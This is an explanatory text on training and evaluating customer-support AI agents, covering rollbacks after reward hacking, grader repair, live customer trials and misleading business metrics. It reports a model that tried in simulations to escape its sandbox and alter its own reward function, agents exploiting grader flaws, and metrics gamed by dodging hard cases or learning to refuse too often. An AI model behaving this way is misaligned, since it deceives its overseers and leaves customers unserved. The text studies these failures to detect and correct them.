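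### After an alarm

The team should stop the run and use the saved checkpoints to find where the exploit began to spread. It can then roll back to the last checkpoint where the exploit was no more common than at the start. In the invented run, that is probably step 100, which also has the second judge's highest score. If tests show that model is good enough, the team can end the training there.

Large developers also roll back training runs. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report, Anthropic undid three days of training in February 2026 after it saw signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and reviewed the environments. More than 10% of them had problems, including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings.

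Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real environments where hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the model tried to escape its sandbox and alter its own reward function, but it had shown no comparable behavior before this training. A support agent with read-only tools could do far less damage, but the result is a reason to discard a badly affected model instead of trying to train the habit out of it.

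Before retraining, the team has to find out which part of the grader failed. It can have a stronger judge regrade the exploited replies with the same rubric. If the stronger judge withdraws the credit, the training judge was at fault. If it gives the same credit but experts prefer the earlier replies, the rubric is missing something. After applying a remedy from the previous section, the team should confirm that the exploited replies now score badly and good replies still score well.

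Fixing one flaw in a grader may lead the model to exploit another. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, and the model exploited a second pattern instead. Exposure had predicted the second pattern in three of those runs. A support team should therefore recalculate the exposures for the rolled-back model and the repaired grader before it retrains.

To see whether the repair worked, the team has to compare the old and new runs on the fixed set of tickets, using the second judge. If it has already used those tickets to choose among many checkpoints, it should confirm the final choice on fresh tickets.

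## Testing with real customers

Held-out tickets can't show how customers will react to a model's replies. The bank's benchmark cuts each conversation at the customer's latest message, and the agent gives one response that nobody answers. If the payroll customer responded to an explanation of the hold with "But can I pay my staff on Friday?", the test would end before her question. The benchmark also leaves out the majority of requests, which the old bot could close by itself.

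Part of the final agent's lead on the benchmark could be luck, because Stoianov and colleagues had also used the benchmark to choose among rewards and checkpoints. If ten versions of an agent all had a true flag rate of 10% and were each tested on 500 answers, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 8%, assuming their errors are independent.

GPT-5.5 also supplied both the training scores and the benchmark verdicts. If it misread one of the bank's rules, training would reinforce the misreading and the agent would get credit for it on the benchmark. A later sample and other judges reduced these risks, but no customer took part in those checks.

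### A trial of five systems

Stoianov and colleagues first ran a nine-day trial with 19,118 customers who had asked about the referral programme. They randomly assigned the customers to five systems, about 3,800 to each. One was the bank's old bot, a hand-built dialogue tree with 20 scenarios, and another was an agent running on GPT-5.5. The other three were trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B: the SFT agent, the final GRPO agent, and a GRPO agent rewarded for writing like an operator.

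Professional assessors then reviewed 800 conversations from each trained agent without knowing which agent had handled them. An error counted if at least three of five assessors put it in the same category.

| | Text answers flagged offline | Met the customer's need offline | Closed without an operator | Operator time per customer, compared with the old bot | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
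| Old bot | – | – | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8–17.5% | 82.9–86.0% | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| SFT | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO, operator style | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| GRPO, final | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

GPT-5.5's offline results depend on whether it critiques its drafts. The final GRPO agent's rate of closing conversations was 2.2 percentage points higher than the SFT agent's, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

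The same assessors found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of the SFT agent's answers and 0.6% of the final GRPO agent's. On the benchmark, the judge had found information from outside the evidence in 6.0% of the SFT agent's answers and 0.8% of the GRPO agent's. For this kind of error, the judge's figures were therefore close to the experts'.

GPT-5.5, which was not fine-tuned, closed slightly more conversations than any trained agent. Most of the improvement over the old bot therefore seems to come from replacing a dialogue tree with an agent that has tools and a well-checked knowledge base. The bank wanted its own model so that it could control costs and avoid depending on an outside provider. The trial didn't include an untrained Qwen agent, so it can't show how much training added to the closure rate. Testing one on customers would have been risky because the offline judge flagged most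 of its text answers.

### The agent that wrote like an operator

Stoianov and colleagues included the operator-style agent to find out whether replies that resemble good operators' replies also settle more requests. They sorted conversations into 15 scenarios and gave each scenario a template with a sample answer, placeholders for amounts and dates, and an expected order of parts. For the payroll ticket, those parts might be an acknowledgement of the customer's worry, an explanation of the hold, the time it expires, and a next step. In the reward, resemblance to the template replaced most of the credit for covering the operator's claims. The rest depended on whether the reply met the customer's need.

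The operator-style agent learned the style. In a separate offline test, a GPT-5.5 judge compared its replies with the final agent's, using the template as a guide, and the operator-style agent won 74.2% of the 415 votes that were not ties. It also scored higher when the judge graded replies one at a time (0.494 against 0.389). The team had calibrated the pairwise judge on 1,500 pairs, where the judge's agreement with the majority vote of three annotators had a kappa of 0.63.

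With real customers, the operator-style agent closed 78.6% of conversations and the final agent closed 84.4%. The 5.8-point gap is far larger than chance would explain. The operator-style agent also saved less than half as much operator time as the final agent. Calibration had shown that the judge's preferences resembled those of human reviewers, but not that customers who received the preferred replies would need less help.

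The two rewards differed in more than style, so the trial can't isolate the effect of style. The operator-style agent's reward used the older harmonic mean and the single rule score, without the ten checks based on assessors' complaints. The agent also answered fewer benchmark conversations in text (78.2% against 88.9%). Its factual errors or missing answers could have sent customers to operators. The trial shows that a higher score for helpful-looking replies doesn't guarantee more closures, but not that imitating operators is harmful.

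Among the three trained agents, those with fewer flagged answers offline closed more conversations. The flag rate therefore matched the customer results better than the offline score for meeting customers' needs, which ranked the SFT agent first. But three agents are too few to establish a rule, and GPT-5.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since it had more flagged answers than the SFT agent and closed the most conversations.

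### The product test

Stoianov and colleagues then compared the final GRPO agent with the old bot for eight days. They again assigned customers at random, with 45% of eligible traffic going to each system. The closure figures cover 17,745 conversations with the agent and 17,552 with the bot.

| | Old bot | GRPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
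| Customer made contact again within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Operator time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Messages per conversation | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Average satisfaction rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Reviewed interactions with any consultation error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the rise in closures is 16.4 to 18.8 points. Repeat contact fell, which makes it less likely that the agent closed more conversations by leaving customers stuck. The small drop in satisfaction was not statistically significant, and only about one conversation in ten received a rating.

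Experts reviewed 747 interactions for consultation errors. Almost all of the improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to the customer's need. These fell from 17.1% to 1.5%, perhaps because the old bot often followed the wrong branch of its dialogue tree. Irrelevant advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, though that could be due to chance.

In a separate review of 722 segments of the agent's conversations, 0.7% contained a critical error (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%), which is below the bank's limit of 5%. There is no matching figure for the old bot, so the review doesn't show whether critical errors became rarer.

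The test also can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the rest of the new system. One of the agent's tools, which finds applications that failed to link to the invited friend, had no equivalent in the old bot. The agent used it in 2.0% of conversations, so the tool could account directly for at most two of the 17.5 points. The results come from one topic, one language and an agent that only reads data, so they don't show that an agent could safely issue refunds or unlock accounts.

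The same agent's closure rate fell from 84.4% of conversations in the trial to 80.8% in the product test, while the bot's rate stayed at 63.3%. Picking the best of several candidates tends to produce a drop like this, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

In the four full weeks of monitoring after launch, the agent closed between 84.4% and 87.8% of conversations. Average satisfaction was about 4.1, compared with 4.38 in the test. Easier requests could explain the higher closure rate, and a change in who answered the survey could explain the lower ratings. The agent may also have been closing conversations it should have handed over. A company can distinguish these explanations more easily if it keeps a small control group after launch.

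### Where offline scores did predict live results

Offline scores worked better at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support agents that run on commercial models with carefully designed prompts and no fine-tuning. LLM judges checked one agent, which handles questions like "Where is my card?", for specific failures, such as not checking the delivery data, mishandling a request for a new card, or writing too much.

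The team tested ten new versions on live customers, starting each at 1% of traffic. Versions with fewer offline failures generally had higher customer satisfaction and served more customers without a human. The two best versions reduced the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised Nubank's Net Promoter Score (the share of enthusiastic respondents minus the share of unhappy ones) by about 37 points. A version that hardly improved offline gained almost nothing with customers.

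This evidence is limited. The team rejected versions with poor offline scores, so nobody knows how those would have done with customers. Later versions also gained new abilities, such as ordering a replacement card without a human, and these alone could raise both kinds of score.

The size of an offline improvement was also a poor guide to the gain in satisfaction when comparing agents. Nubank's debt agent reduced its failure rate by 3.5 points, and its satisfaction score rose by 40. The credit-limit agent reduced two kinds of failure by about 15 and 11 points, but its score rose by 4.5.

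Nubank's judges predicted live results and the bank's style judge didn't, possibly because Nubank's checked for steps a customer needs to get a problem solved, while the style judge checked for resemblance to an operator. A sensible approach is to use offline checks for specific failures to decide which versions to test on customers, then choose the final version from the live results.

### Measures that can improve while service gets worse

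Every common business measure can improve without the agent getting better. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise satisfaction with its agent by sending hard cases straight to human staff. Suppose the agent satisfies 90% of customers on 800 easy tickets and 40% on 200 hard ones, or 80% overall. If it hands over all the hard tickets, its satisfaction rate rises to 90% even though its replies are no better. Comparing the agent's ratings with those of human staff is also unfair to the staff, who receive the cases it passes on.

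| Measure | How it can improve while service gets worse | What to pair it with |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without an operator | The payroll customer gives up and calls her card issuer | Repeat contact on every channel |
| Resolution rate | The company counts silence as success | Expert review of randomly chosen "resolved" conversations |
| Transfer rate | The agent ignores requests for a person | The share of such requests it grants |
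| Repeat contact | Customers switch to another channel or leave the company | Contacts on all channels, and account closures |
| Satisfaction | The agent hands over hard cases, or unhappy customers skip the survey | Transfer rate, survey response rate and ratings for the whole conversation, including any human part |

An even better measure counts the conversations that closed without an operator and led to no further contact within a set period. The bank published separate totals for the two conditions, so this measure can only be given as a range. If both rates cover the same conversations, 51.9% to 71.1% of the agent's conversations met both conditions with a 48-hour limit, compared with 29.2% to 63.3% of the bot's. The agent probably did better, but the ranges overlap.

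Reply speed can also affect ratings, even when the answers are the same. NYU Tandon's *Faster Isn't Better* reports an experiment in which users rated a chatbot most useful when it took nine seconds to reply. The experiment wasn't specific to customer support, but a team comparing two agents should still record how quickly each one replies.

Gao and colleagues tested OlaMind in two of ByteDance's services by measuring resolution and transfer rates. They randomly split users between OlaMind and the existing agent, which also used a language model. A session counted as resolved if the user marked it as resolved.

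| | Sessions | Change in resolution rate | Change in transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community support, Cold-Start model | 5,000 | +11.79% | −2.55% |
| Community support, finished model | 14,100 | +28.92% | −6.08% |
| Livestreams, Cold-Start model | 17,600 | +8.10% | −1.88% |
| Livestreams, finished model | 8,800 | +18.42% | −7.12% |

All four results were statistically significant. The two measures are useful together because a company could reduce transfers by blocking them, but users would then probably mark fewer sessions resolved. The size of the gains is unclear without the starting rates. If users had marked half of the sessions resolved before, "+28.92%" could mean a new rate of about 64% if the change is relative, or 79% if it is in percentage points.

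After launch, human annotators checked dialogues daily and found risky statements in fewer than 0.05% of them and hallucinations in fewer than 10%. The finished model had higher rates of both in the offline test, but that test used sessions picked for potential safety problems.

### When a resolution earns money

The definition of a resolution matters even more when a vendor charges for each one. Intercom, a software company, sells a support agent called Fin for $0.99 per outcome. For billing, Intercom counts a resolution when the customer confirms that an answer helped or doesn't reply for 24 hours after an answer. A frustrated customer who leaves therefore counts as a resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person first.

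A customer's silence after a clarifying question doesn't count as a resolution. Suppose the payroll customer leaves without replying. Intercom earns 99 cents if Fin guessed what she needed and answered, but nothing if Fin asked whether she needed to sign in or needed the held money.

Fin's *General intelligence isn’t the bottleneck* argues that charging for outcomes gives every part of the company the same goal as the customer, a resolution that works. The company also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. But a post on Intercom's forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that this misses people who later call or email. In another post, *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), a Fin customer reports that many conversations counted as resolved because the person stopped replying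 were not actually resolved. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Intercom bases its claims for Apex, Fin's own model, on resolution rate. It told VentureBeat that Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 and 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* adds that one large gaming company's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% after it switched to Apex. Intercom is reporting on its own product, and it gives no sample sizes or description of the tests. The two-point lead over Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could be a real improvement, or it could come from Apex answering more often when asking a question or handing off to a person would have been better.

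According to Fin's page for the newer Apex 2.0, it produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. Confirmed resolutions are a better measure because the customer has to indicate that the answer helped. If the increase is relative, it would raise a confirmed resolution rate of 30% to about 32.6%.

The definition also affects training. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained Apex with reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes. If such a reward counts silence as success, it can favor replies that make customers give up. A company that wants to train on live outcomes could give credit only for confirmed resolutions, but then many conversations that went well would get no credit.

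### Returning live errors to the data

Live reviews produce a steady supply of mistakes to learn from. In the weeks after the bank's launch, assessors found consultation errors in 1,644 of 13,615 reviewed conversations, or about 12%. The right use for an error depends on its cause:

| What reviewers find in a payroll conversation | What the team adds or changes |
|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong team because past tickets recorded that team | A corrected label |
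| The agent wrote "You'll be able to run payroll on Friday", and the rubric allowed it | A criterion against promises that the records don't support |
| The agent guessed who had typed the wrong passwords | An example of saying that the records don't show this, paired with a ticket where they do |
| The agent correctly quoted an outdated rule | An edit to the knowledge base, with no new training example |

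Gupta and colleagues divide this work into two loops. In the fast loop, the team traces an offline failure to one part of the prompt, fixes it and tests again. In the slow loop, the team looks for patterns in live results, such as low satisfaction among one group of customers, and may add a procedure or redesign a tool. Analysts who label conversations also explain each verdict in writing, and the team uses those explanations to improve the judges' instructions. In Gupta and colleagues' experience, a few hundred good labels are enough for an effective check.

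Errors that customers report are not a random sample. If a team adds a refusal example for each one, the agent may learn to decline too often, much as the bank's agent learned from its filtered data to exit. Each new refusal example should therefore be part of a contrast pair. A model can still be helpful when a large share of its training examples are refusals. *FinRAG-12B* describes a question-answering model for banks whose training data included 22% unanswerable questions. It reports that the model said "I don't know" 12% of the time, compared with 20.2% for GPT-4.1, and that query resolution rose by 7.1 points in live use.

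The team also has to keep these errors out of its test set. The safest way is to randomly assign each customer to a training group or a test group before anyone reads the conversation. Reviewers can count errors in both groups, but developers should write new examples and criteria only from the training group. A criterion based on a test conversation also leaks information, because training on it teaches the model what that test will check. As with past tickets, the final test for each release should also use conversations that are newer than anything in the training data.

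Past failures are still useful for checking that an old problem hasn't returned, but they exaggerate progress. Suppose a model fails on any ticket 10% of the time, at random. If a team collects 100 tickets the model failed and runs it on them again, about 90 will pass even though the model hasn't changed. The team should run both the old and new models on those tickets, and measure overall progress on a fresh random sample.

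A successful agent also changes the data available for its successor. Once it closes four conversations in five by itself, operators answer only the rest, which are mostly harder or more unusual. If a small random share of customers went straight to operators, the company would still get reference answers for ordinary tickets. It could also keep comparing the agent with operators on repeat contact and satisfaction.
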